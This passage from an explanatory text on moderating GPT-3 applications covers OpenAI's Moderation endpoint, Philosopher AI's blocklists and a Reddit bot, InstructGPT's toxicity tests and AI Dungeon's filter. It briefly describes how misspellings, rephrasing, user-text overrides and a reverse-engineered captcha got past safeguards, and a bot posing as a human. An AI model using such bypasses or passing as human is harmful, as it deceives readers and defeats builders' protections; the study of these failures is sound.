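When OpenAI announced the Moderation endpoint, it called the new classifier faster and more accurate. Developers could use it for free on text from OpenAI's API, but not on text from elsewhere. Inworld, an early customer that makes AI characters, used the endpoint to keep them appropriate for their audiences.

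The best description of the classifier is a paper by OpenAI's staff, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They divided undesired text into five categories and listed some similar text that should pass:

| Category | Undesired | Severe subcategory | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Erotic content | Content involving minors | Sex education, medical text |
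| Hateful | Derogatory stereotypes, support for hateful statements | Threats and calls for violence | Neutral mentions of a group, quotation for commentary |
| Violence | Threats, support for violence | Extremely graphic violence | Neutral depictions in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic descriptions, support for self-harm | None | Not specified |
| Harassment | Text that may torment or annoy real people | None | Not specified |

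The classifier produces eight scores, one for each category and one for each severe subcategory. In August 2022 it produced only seven, because the harassment score was not ready.

"I will kill you" counts as violence under these definitions. Markov and colleagues acknowledged that the same sentence may be fine in a story, but the classifier receives only the text, without information about the application.

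At launch, the endpoint also scored only four of the nine kinds of content that OpenAI had prohibited in November 2021: hate, violence, self-harm and adult content. It had no score for spam, deception, malware or political campaigning, so text could pass the check and still break OpenAI's rules.

### How OpenAI trained it

Undesired text is rare. Markov and colleagues found that about 96.6 percent of a random sample from the API was safe and only 0.03 percent contained hateful threats. Someone who labelled 2,000 random samples would, on average, find less than one such threat. They therefore used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps choose what people label next:

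1. OpenAI draws a large random sample of its customers' traffic, masks personal information and scores every text with the latest classifier.
2. It picks some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. It combines these, adjusts the mix so that it is more varied, and sends the texts to people for labelling.
4. It trains a new version on the enlarged dataset and starts again.

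To test active learning, OpenAI began with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran three rounds. In each round, it scored 500,000 samples of real traffic and had people label about 2,000. About 40 percent of the texts chosen by active learning were undesired in some way, compared with 3.4 percent of those chosen at random. Active learning also found 22 times as many hateful threats as random selection.

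Because bad text was rare, the labellers' work was also hard to check. Someone who marked everything safe would agree with an auditor about 97 percent of the time. So for each category, auditors checked ten texts that labellers had marked undesired and ten to which the classifier gave a probability above 50 percent. To find mistakes in the existing data, the team periodically split it in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They then audited a sample of the texts where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30 percent of the sample was mislabelled, people relabelled every text where the two disagreed.

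Where real examples were still too scarce, OpenAI had GPT-3 write some. One template was for a forum post by a teenage girl about a friend who had cut herself the week before. The post had to contain the word "camera" and avoid the phrase "self-harm." These constraints varied the examples and kept the classifier from relying on the obvious keyword.

The team also used invented sentences to reduce bias. Early versions of the classifier had rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket," which made it harmless. The classifier then had to learn that neither the insult nor the group's name alone made a sentence hateful.

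OpenAI compared versions using AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are undesired, and recall is the share of undesired texts that are flagged. Lowering the cutoff, the score above which a text is flagged, raises recall and usually lowers precision. AUPRC summarizes this trade-off over every possible cutoff, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

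On real traffic, each kind of training data contributed very differently:

| Training data | Hateful | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic texts | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| The same plus 60,000 labelled texts from customers' traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 |

Markov and colleagues also tried to get more out of the public data. Public datasets consist largely of short texts from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, whereas API traffic is longer and often includes worked examples. They added a second component, called a critic, which tries to give the two kinds of text different scores, and trained the classifier to minimize

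classification error + 0.01 × |average critic score on public text − average critic score on API text|

The classifier does best if it represents both kinds of text so similarly that the critic cannot distinguish them. This training method raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 when the classifier had only public texts to learn from, but only from 0.621 to 0.632 once the team had 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic.

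This is a good argument for having the provider build the classifier. OpenAI could draw on traffic from every application, whereas Galley's two programmers had only their own subscribers' questions about lobsters. Markov and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had consent from all customers whose data it used and that customers could opt out. These customers were the application builders, and the paper does not mention asking end users, who had typed much of the text.

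### OpenAI's test results

For a baseline, Markov and colleagues used Perspective API, the classifier for online comments with which Gehman and colleagues had measured GPT-3's toxicity. Some of these AUPRC scores compare categories that match only roughly, and the table marks them with an asterisk:

| Test set | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test set, sexual | 0.871* | 0.970 |
| OpenAI's test set, hateful | 0.691 | 0.797 |
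| OpenAI's test set, violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| OpenAI's test set, self-harm | No such category | 0.807 |
| Jigsaw comments, threats | 0.749 | 0.614* |
| Jigsaw comments, toxic | 0.977 | 0.930* |
| Tweets, hateful | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| Tweets, offensive | 0.792* | 0.702* |
| Posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum | 0.875 | 0.905 |

Each classifier mostly did best on data from its own maker, which in Perspective's case is Jigsaw, a Google unit. On the tweets and forum posts, which are a fairer test, OpenAI's classifier was somewhat better at finding hate but worse at finding offensive language. The paper does not compare the endpoint with the old content filter, so it does not support OpenAI's statement that the endpoint was more accurate. A builder also cannot work out from an AUPRC how many harmless texts the endpoint will flag, because that depends on the cutoff.

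Markov and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in the classifier. The word "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" the sexual score, even after the work with templates. Deliberate misspellings could get past the classifier. Only about 5 percent of the training data was in languages other than English, and they had not rigorously tested the classifier on those languages. They had fitted the categories to largely American data. They also warned that settling disagreements between labellers by majority vote can erase the views of minorities, including those whom hate speech targets.

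### The people who labelled the text

OpenAI found its labellers through outside vendors, which Markov and colleagues did not name. According to their paper, counselors vetted the labellers and explained the risks beforehand, the vendors gave them access to mental health resources, and the labellers could opt out at any time.

In a TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) described much harsher conditions. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text snippets to Sama, an outsourcing firm, where about three dozen workers in Kenya labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Perrigo reviewed payslips and internal documents and interviewed four workers, who all said they had been mentally scarred. They said counseling sessions were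 rare and unhelpful.

Sama disputed some of this. Workers recalled a quota of 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, but the company said 70. It put their pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour and said they could see a therapist individually at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end. It attributed the early end to a separate project in which OpenAI had asked for images that included illegal categories, a request OpenAI called a miscommunication. The workers said their managers had also blamed bad press over Sama's work for Facebook.

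These workers probably labelled data for the Moderation endpoint, but nobody has established that they did. OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that they had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic text, which it later built into ChatGPT. Their three subjects match three of the endpoint's categories, and OpenAI published its paper five months after the last delivery. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) also describes the endpoint as ChatGPT's hate speech filter. But Perrigo never mentions the endpoint, and OpenAI does not disclose its vendors, so it may have used other labellers. The evidence about pay and distress is strong for the Sama project, but its connection to this classifier remains an inference.

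### The two designs compared

| | Content filter | Moderation endpoint, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the builder sent | The text, wrapped in a prompt ending in "Label:" | The text alone |
| What came back | 0, 1 or 2, with log-probabilities | A flag and a score for each category |
| Who applied the cutoff | The builder's code | OpenAI, though builders could set their own from the scores |
| What OpenAI disclosed | Instructions and sample code | A paper, test results and a labelled dataset |

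With the endpoint, developers no longer had to do the arithmetic that had confused people in Osho's thread. They could also handle each type of harm separately, so the maker of a horror game could allow a high score for violence and still block anything sexual.

But builders still had to send the text to the classifier and decide what to do with the result, whereas Microsoft built a filter into its own service for OpenAI's models. If Galley's programmers forgot to make this second request, neither the old classifier nor the new one would protect their subscribers.

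### Independent audits

Hartmann and colleagues tested OpenAI's endpoint and four rival services between March and August 2024. They used datasets that people had already labelled, each with equal amounts of hateful and harmless text. OpenAI's results varied enormously with the kind of text:

| Dataset | Kind of text | Harmless text flagged | Hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long comments, explicit hate | 17.1% | 25.6% |
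| HateXplain | Short posts, explicit hate | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Implied stereotypes | 9.0% | 53.4% |

The Moderation endpoint flagged too much crude language and missed more than half of the implied hate. The other services had similar problems, though OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better overall.

When hateful text is rare, a false positive rate of 17 percent can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose an application produces 10,000 texts and 100 of them are hateful. At the Civil Comments rates, the endpoint would catch about 74 of those and also flag nearly 1,700 harmless ones, or about 23 false alarms for every correct flag. Galley would surely do better, because recipes differ so much from arguments in a comment section, but an application for fiction or political debate might not.

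Hartmann and colleagues traced many of the errors to particular words. Names of groups, such as "gay" and "muslim," made harmless sentences more likely to be flagged, while cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" made hateful ones less likely to be. When the researchers swapped the names of groups in otherwise identical sentences, OpenAI's scores changed less than those of the other four services. They also found that some errors came from poorly chosen cutoffs, which a builder could in principle correct, but OpenAI offered little guidance on this. It advised splitting long texts into chunks of under 2,000 characters without explaining what to do if only one chunk was flagged.

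Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at false positives. For each of nine identity groups, they divided the false positive rate for text about that group by the rate for the whole dataset:

suppression = false positive rate for the group ÷ overall false positive rate

A service that wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless text about disability and 5 percent of all harmless text scores 2 for disability, the ratio of the two rates. Across five services, including OpenAI's, text about most groups scored above 1, with the exceptions of straight people and Christians. The reasons for the flags followed stereotypes. Text about disability was more likely to be flagged for self-harm, and text about non-Christian religions for hate or violence. The services made fewer such mistakes on the kind of longer,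 creative text that people generate with AI, which is somewhat reassuring for builders of writing tools.

Classifiers also disagree with one another. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran seven systems on 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the study found that OpenAI's endpoint was less consistent in its decisions than some of the others, and that Mistral's was the most likely to flag text as hate. The systems agreed more often about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education or class. A builder who changes suppliers may therefore unintentionally change what end users can write about.

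Rankings also depend heavily on the test. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) compared OpenAI's classifier with a model called SafePhi using F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. SafePhi scored higher on a large mixed dataset (0.89 to 0.77), but OpenAI's classifier scored higher on tweets with subtler hate (0.65 to 0.53).

All these error rates assume that the human labels are right, which is often debatable. When Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample of the endpoint's apparent false positives, they judged 10 percent to be hateful after all and were unsure about another 13 percent. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on another classifier, notes that OpenAI's own public dataset marks some personal accounts of sports injuries and past self-harm as unsafe, and argues that a classifier could reasonably pass them. People within one community may also disagree. Chance and Pattichis (2026),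 in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked LGBTQIA+, Black and women social media users about slurs that their own groups had reclaimed. The answers matched Perspective's ratings poorly, but they also varied so much that the researchers doubted whether belonging to a group is enough to settle what counts as hateful.

### What builders get today

OpenAI replaced the classifier behind the endpoint in September 2024, just after Hartmann and colleagues had finished, so their figures do not describe the current model. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the new classifier is based on GPT-4o and can also check images. It adds two categories for advice on committing crimes, and it outperformed its predecessor in 98 percent of the 40 languages tested.

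The gains in English are uneven. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists AUPRC scores for the current model, apparently on the same public test set that OpenAI released in 2022. The score for harassment rose from 0.619 to 0.832 and the score for violence from 0.737 to 0.875, but the score for hate barely changed, at 0.790 compared with 0.797. Changes to the definitions may account for some of these differences. The document repeats the 2022 bias result from the experiment with templates and includes no bias measurement of the current model.

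The endpoint is still free, and builders can now use it on text from any source. According to *Moderation*, OpenAI's current guide for developers, it covers 13 categories. Builders can also request the scores together with a completion instead of sending a second request, but the model still generates its text as usual, and builders have to check the scores before showing it to anyone. If an application displays the text as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the text is complete. OpenAI tells builders to treat the scores as "signals" for their own policies and warns that even a polite refusal can be flagged if it discusses something harmful. Builders who set their own cutoffs may have to adjust them whenever OpenAI updates the moderation model.

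OpenAI would still rather flag too much than miss something harmful, according to *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, a help page about its testing site for developers. Developers on OpenAI's forum complained in 2025 that the current model was "way too sensitive." OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests that those who want something different write their own filter.

Another drawback of relying on OpenAI's Moderation endpoint is that it sometimes fails. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) records a partial outage of about a day and a half that November. Developers whose requests failed had to choose between showing users unchecked text and showing them nothing.

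## Philosopher AI and the safeguards a builder could add

OpenAI's classifiers checked text that GPT-3 had already written. Builders could also add safeguards around the prompt, before GPT-3 wrote anything: hidden instructions, lists of blocked inputs and fixed refusals. Philosopher AI, which opened to the public in August 2020, relied on such safeguards, and journalists soon found cases where they failed.

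Murat Ayfer, a programmer in Vancouver, made Philosopher AI. A visitor typed a question or a topic, and the site returned up to six paragraphs of reflections on it. In *Philosopher AI*, his announcement on the product-listing site Product Hunt, Ayfer described an experiment in prompt engineering, or wording a prompt so that the model produces what the builder wants. He wanted a fairly consistent persona "that tries to avoid inappropriate content." According to the technology site The Next Web, he also called it "fundamentally a GPT-3 experiment in output safety, reliability," and the balance between predictable and unpredictable text. He admitted that the philosopher only mimicked having opinions, so the same question could get contradictory answers.

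### What a hidden prompt does to a base model

A base model doesn't answer questions by default. Before quizzing GPT-3 in 2020, the programmer Kevin Lacker gave it a sample question about life expectancy in the United States, with its answer. He explains in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* that GPT-3 needs such a prompt to generate answers. A prompt can set up a persona in the same way. If the document so far is a conversation with a thoughtful philosopher, the most likely continuation is something such a philosopher might say.

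But the hidden prompt only changes what is likely. Write *h* for the hidden prompt, *u* for the end user's text and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ for the tokens of the completion. GPT-3 gives the whole completion this probability:

P(*t*₁ … *t*ₙ | *h*, *u*) = P(*t*₁ | *h*, *u*) × P(*t*₂ | *h*, *u*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *h*, *u*, *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁)

The builder chooses *h*, which affects every factor on the right, so a good persona can make an insult much rarer. However, GPT-3 computes each factor with a function that never reaches zero, so no wording of *h* can rule an insult out. The end user's text also affects every factor. If *u* resembles the opening of many hateful web pages, it makes hateful output more likely again. Builders could tell the API to skip improbable tokens, but that removes unusual words of every kind, and an insult may be a probable token.

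Long answers make this worse. Suppose a persona works so well that only 1 paragraph in 100 is offensive. If the paragraphs were independent, the chance of at least one offensive paragraph in a six-paragraph answer would be

1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 0.059,

or about one answer in 17. In practice they aren't independent, because GPT-3 continues from whatever it has just written. The offensive paragraphs would tend to cluster, which would spoil fewer answers but spoil them more thoroughly.

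Packt's *Preventing inappropriate and offensive results*, from the same handbook for GPT-3 builders, calls steering the model with the prompt the simplest way to avoid inappropriate text. A builder could write a persona in an afternoon without training a model.

### Blocked inputs and fixed refusals

With blocking, the software checks an end user's text against the builder's list. If the text matches, as "kill" could in Galley's case, the software shows a fixed refusal and sends nothing to GPT-3. GPT-3 then can't return an offensive completion, and the builder doesn't pay for any tokens.

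A word list blocks only the words its author thought of, and it blocks them whatever they mean in a sentence. If Galley's programmers block "breast," their subscribers lose many chicken recipes. If the software looks for strings of letters instead of whole words, blocking "ass" also blocks "molasses" and "sea bass." A list of blocked inputs also doesn't filter the completion, so an innocent question can still get a vile answer.

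A fixed refusal is predictable because the builder has already read it. But it also shows a curious end user roughly where the boundary is, and the user is then likely to rephrase the question.

### The tests of August and September 2020

In its August test, The Next Web found that Philosopher AI would discuss the meaning of life but often refused more sensitive questions. Adding a single word to one refused question produced a very opinionated answer. The reporter could not determine what triggered the refusals. A Reddit user had noticed that the application accepted clichéd philosophical questions and refused those with absurd, controversial or offensive words.

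A month later, the same site tried more prompts for The Next Web's *GPT-3’s bigotry is exactly why devs shouldn’t use the internet to train* (2020):

| What the tester typed | What came back |
|---|---|
| Almost anything with the word "black," including questions about the color | A refusal |
| "white people" | A refusal |
| "how do we heal the racial divide in America?" | A refusal |
| "how do we end racism?" | An answer |
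| "LGBTQ rights," "gay people," "do lesbians exist?" | A refusal |
| "what is a transsexual?" | A bigoted answer, then a refusal later in the testing |
| "is it good to be queer?" | A bigoted answer, and fresh output when resubmitted |

The article described the racism it got from the application as blatant, the kind usually found in the worst corners of social media.

These results look like they came from a word list, which may have included "racial" and "gay" but not "racism" or "queer." The tester could discuss black only by asking about "blackness" as a color, which a list of whole words would let through. This is a guess, because Ayfer had not explained the mechanism. It fits less well with the application's refusal of "tell me a joke," which came with a slightly different message from the one for a racist joke. There may have been a second check, or GPT-3 may simply have written the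 refusal in the role of a humorless philosopher.

Philosopher AI's filter, however it worked, blocked harmless questions about a color and let through questions that produced bigoted answers. A user who asked about Black philosophers would probably have received no answer. Proebsting and colleagues later measured a similar fault in moderation classifiers.

A longer list would not have solved the problem. According to *Incident 356* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, users reported offensive results that September on subjects such as feminism and Ethiopia. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane asked for a philosophical text about Ethiopia and got one that she called factually wrong and grossly racist. A builder could add Ethiopia to the list, but blocking every country or movement that people are prejudiced about would leave few subjects for Philosopher AI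 to write about.

The testers' reports show that bigotry was easy to find, but we can't estimate from them how often ordinary visitors saw it, because the testers were looking for failures and tried a few dozen prompts at most.

Ayfer seems to have been making changes while The Next Web was testing. Early on, typing "Black people" produced a message that made it seem as if the AI didn't want to write about the subject. Later, the same prompt produced a message explaining that the developers had blocked it. The reporter thought this was a small change but a more honest one. The earlier message attributed the refusal to GPT-3, which may never have received the prompt, while the later one told users that a person had made the decision and whom to complain to if they disagreed.

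Ayfer could not retrain GPT-3, but he evidently could intervene, because the question about transsexuals went from a bigoted answer to a refusal during the testing. He could only patch one question at a time, after someone had found it. The article was therefore only half right when it concluded that the bigotry was an inherent flaw of the system and that nobody had failed to stop it.

### The bot on AskReddit

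In the fall of 2020, an account named thegentlemetre began answering questions on AskReddit, a Reddit forum with more than 30 million users. It posted about once a minute, often at length, for more than a week. One popular post described a colony of people living in elevator shafts, and another claimed that the Illuminati had controlled humanity since the beginning of time.

The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* reports that the account came under suspicion when another user asked how anyone could write such long, deep posts so quickly. The posts reminded Philip Winston, a software engineer, of GPT-3, so he asked about them on a Reddit forum for the model. There a user called Wiskkey recognized the style of Philosopher AI, according to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020). Many of the posts were six paragraphs long, the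 most that Philosopher AI would produce. In a comment about the monster Cthulhu, the label "Phil. AI:" appeared twice in the middle of the text. Ayfer's hidden prompt was therefore probably laid out like a script, with GPT-3 occasionally repeating the speaker's name.

Wiskkey told Ayfer, who confirmed that the posts came from his application and fixed it. Ayfer explained to Gizmodo that someone had reverse-engineered the iPhone app to get around its captcha, a test meant to keep automated programs out. His server had evidently accepted requests from a program that had never passed the test. The long posts stopped, although Gizmodo noticed two later one-sentence replies, which the account's owner may have typed by hand.

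The most troubling post was a reply to a question for people who had once been suicidal. The account wrote that it had often felt like killing itself and that its parents, teachers and friends had kept it alive. The post got 157 upvotes and some heartfelt responses. A list of blocked inputs could have stopped the question, but a check on the completion would probably have passed it, because praise for supportive parents is harmless. The harm came from readers' belief that a person had lived through it. The same words would have deceived hardly anyone on Philosopher AI's own site, where they would have appeared under the name of an AI.

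A safeguard against this kind of misuse has to check who is sending requests and how often. Ayfer had one, the captcha, but it failed. Rate limits for each end user, which OpenAI later made a common condition of approval, would at least have slowed the posts. In the published accounts, Reddit users noticed the problem and Ayfer fixed it, with no mention of OpenAI stepping in. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 120* lists Ayfer and OpenAI as the system's developers and the person who deployed it on Reddit as unknown.

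Ayfer told Gizmodo that he had built Philosopher AI partly to learn about the difficulties of releasing AI systems. He said that all AI products clearly needed excellent testing and abuse prevention.

### Asking a model to be respectful

None of this shows whether the persona made GPT-3 less offensive. Testing that requires running the same prompts with and without the instruction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports such a comparison, run at OpenAI on both GPT-3 and a new family of models called InstructGPT.

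They made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further, with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good responses to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' responses to the same prompt, from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score.
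3. The imitating model wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and the researchers adjusted the first model to earn higher scores. They penalized it for drifting too far from where it had started.

For a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*₁ and a rejected response *y*₂, the reward model learns by minimizing

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

Here *r* is the score. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, σ(2) is about 0.88, so the reward model predicts that a contractor would choose it about 88 percent of the time. Training widens the gap when the predicted probability is too low and narrows or reverses it when the prediction is wrong.

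To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of half-sentences that Gehman and colleagues had used on GPT-3. They chose prompts spread fairly evenly from harmless to very toxic, which makes the scores higher than they would be for typical text. Each model completed the prompts three times: with no instruction, after a request to continue in a "polite, respectful, and unbiased manner," and after a request to be as biased and offensive as possible. Perspective API scored the results. These are the averages for the largest models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

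| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Asking GPT-3 to be respectful had practically no effect, while the same request lowered InstructGPT's toxicity score by about 16 percent. Without the request, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. The new training had made the model follow instructions more closely but had not made its language less toxic in general. When people asked for abuse, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

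According to the paper's summary, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. The average toxicity scores differ by only 16 percent, possibly because the summary counts only toxic outputs while the average includes all outputs. Human raters judged completions of 1,729 prompts and broadly agreed with Perspective that InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful and about as toxic when not.

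This result weakens Ayfer's approach but doesn't rule it out. The researchers tested a single sentence of instruction, whereas a builder could fill a prompt with examples of a philosopher answering courteously, and base models follow examples better than instructions. The smallest GPT-3 model tested, with 1.3 billion parameters, also responded slightly, its score falling from 0.228 to 0.211, although the 6-billion-parameter model did not. And the researchers always took the model's most probable continuation, so the averages are a poor guide to the rare, awful completions that appear when a product samples more freely. Still, a builder who only added "be respectful" to the top of a GPT-3 prompt probably achieved nothing.

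The instruction to be respectful and unbiased also made InstructGPT score as more biased on one set of sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differed only in a detail such as a name, with one more stereotypical than the other, and the researchers measured how evenly each model divided its probability between them. An even split scores 1 bit and total certainty scores 0, so a lower score counts as more bias. With the instruction, InstructGPT's score fell from 0.413 to 0.243. Ouyang and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the bias and thought the instruction might just make the model more certain of its choices, stereotypical or otherwise.

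### When instruction-following became the default

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API and announced the change in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). VentureBeat reported that customers had been able to try the models for more than a year and that about half of the API's traffic already went through them.

The most obvious change for builders was that they could write a prompt as an instruction instead of writing the start of a document for GPT-3 to continue. Jan Leike, one of the researchers, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if filling in a list on a web page. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back. In 85 percent of comparisons, contractors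 preferred its responses to GPT-3's. They also rated its responses as more suitable for a customer assistant and found that it kept more reliably to explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs. A hidden prompt was therefore a better safeguard than it had been for Ayfer. Galley's programmers could now tell the model to play a chef who discussed only food, with a fair chance that it would do so.

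The new default did not refuse much, however, because the researchers had put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm during training. When they asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting. GPT-3 produced a list of further questions, including how to get away with murder and how to win back an ex-girlfriend. Its reply was safer, but only because it failed to answer the question. Ouyang and colleagues considered refusals important but hard to get right, because the harm depends on the application. For example, someone building a toxicity classifier may have a good reason to ask for toxic text.

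OpenAI therefore kept its other safeguards. In the January announcement, it promised to continue reviewing applications, providing content filters and monitoring for misuse, and it called reliable refusal an open research problem. It also said that sexual, violent or denigrating output was equally rare with both models on prompts from real customers. So for a builder with ordinary users, the switch probably improved the answers far more than it improved safety.

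By September 2022, developers knew that text from an end user could override a builder's instructions.

InstructGPT's training method later became the basis for ChatGPT's, including the way it handles refusals, according to freeCodeCamp's review of the paper. Providers have also begun writing hidden prompts. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison found signs that GPT-5 came with one even when builders used it through the API. Willison (2025) presumed that OpenAI's instructions took precedence over the builder's. He wanted OpenAI to document them because he, much like earlier visitors to Philosopher AI, could not see exactly what the model was receiving.

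## AI Dungeon: a provider's demand and a builder's hurried filter

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the Utah startup Latitude, let players type any action they wanted. In April 2021, under pressure from OpenAI, Latitude introduced a filter against sexual stories involving children. Few players objected to the aim, but the filter also flagged innocent sentences, Latitude's staff read private stories, and the company banned some players for text that the model had written.

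### A game without a script

In AI Dungeon, the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next, whereas the programmers of a traditional adventure game write the possible events in advance. The story continues for as long as the player likes. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive and co-founder, gave Utah Business the example of a player who hands a pastry to a dragon and ends up opening a bakery with the dragon.

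AI Dungeon began as a hackathon project and launched in late 2019 on an OpenAI model that predated GPT-3. It had 100,000 players in its first week and more than a million six weeks later. Latitude moved the game to GPT-3 in July 2020, a month after OpenAI opened its API. In a post about a more capable model, probably GPT-3, Latitude described finding a magic book in the game and reading whole sections of it as the model made up a theory of magic.

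The game became a showcase for GPT-3 because the public could try the model through it while developers were still on a waitlist. The game was also about as open-ended as an application can be.

The game's safe mode was on by default. When the Utah Business reporter turned it off, her first adventure, about a princess rescuing her kingdom, quickly became pornographic. Walton told her in February 2021 that Latitude hadn't expected this. He said that developers of ordinary games start with nothing and program each possibility, whereas with AI "you start out with everything possible" and have to add constraints. Latitude was working on the problem and wanted to help players avoid content they disliked, but it didn't intend to police their stories.

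### Who found the stories

OpenAI's account became public first. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, which draws on Tom Simonite's reporting for Wired, a new monitoring system showed that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual stories involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to take immediate action. "This is not the future for AI that any of us want," Altman said.

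Latitude told it differently in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, a help page with a 2023 copyright date:

| | OpenAI's account | Latitude's account |
|---|---|---|
| How the stories came to light | A new monitoring system detected them | Latitude became aware that players were publishing them |
| Who approached whom | OpenAI asked Latitude to act | Latitude initiated conversations with OpenAI |
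| When the account appeared | Spring 2021 | By 2023, after Latitude had changed suppliers |

Both accounts could be largely true. Latitude's staff could see stories that players shared through a feature called Explore, while OpenAI could monitor the requests that reached GPT-3, including those for unpublished stories. Perhaps Latitude began a general conversation about safety, and OpenAI then looked more closely at the traffic and made its demand because of what it found.

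The other evidence slightly favors OpenAI. Three weeks after the filter appeared, Utah Business reported that Latitude had acted after OpenAI's team shared its concerns. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team that spring, also says he discovered the problem. He wrote this in an October 2025 essay for the New York Times, which the Indian newspaper DT Next republished as *Moral hazard*. Adler has an interest in defending his own role. But Walton ruled out policing stories in February, which would have been odd if Latitude already knew about the ones involving children, so Latitude probably learned of them later.

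The two versions differ on who spoke first, which affects who is to blame. A builder who reports a problem and receives an ultimatum in return has more reason to complain than one who waits to be caught.

Latitude also says that OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit such stories, and that it agreed with the change. OpenAI's public changelog has no entry between 12 March and 4 August 2021, and the August entry concerns computer code. OpenAI may have told Latitude about the change privately. But in April 2021 Latitude announced that the stories violated "our policies" and that it had zero tolerance for them, so the rule sounds like one Latitude already had.

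### Latitude's two options

According to Latitude, OpenAI gave it a choice between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex and fantasy violence. OpenAI was its only supplier of language models, and Latitude believed it faced a real risk of being shut down. It decided to build its own filter.

This is Latitude's account of the negotiation, but its complaint about OpenAI's filter is believable. If Latitude meant the content filter that OpenAI offered other builders, that filter would have labeled a lot of the game's text unsafe, because the game was full of sword fights. Latitude also needed to separate one kind of sexual story from others, which OpenAI's tools could not do until the Moderation endpoint came out more than 15 months later.

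The deadline is harder to judge. OpenAI had good reason not to let its model keep writing such stories while Latitude spent months perfecting a classifier. A temporary restriction on all sexual content might have given Latitude time to build a better filter, though it would have angered the many adults who played for that purpose. Neither company mentions that option in its account.

### The filter of 26 April

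Latitude switched on its filter on 26 April 2021 as a test, without telling players. Some of them began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" and had to work out for themselves which stories caused it. The wording made a company's decision look like a limitation of the model, as Philosopher AI's early refusals had.

The next day Latitude said in a public statement that the test was meant to stop sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy characters who appeared to be minors. The company promised to keep supporting other adult content.

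By then players had found that the filter caught much more. The best-known example, which TechSpot reported, was "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop." Latitude did not publish the filter's design, but a filter that looked for a child's age near a sexual phrase would flag this sentence, because it contains "8-year-old" and "turn on," which can have a sexual meaning. Techdirt's description of the filter as a blocklist fits this explanation, although Latitude's statement called it a "model."

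Players gave more examples in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*. One had written about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, and the filter flagged the story right after a swearword. In the same player's story about a mother, the filter blocked the AI from mentioning her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. Walton acknowledged that these flags were mistakes. Players also posted text that the filter should have caught but didn't, so Latitude could not fix the filter simply by making it stricter or more lenient.

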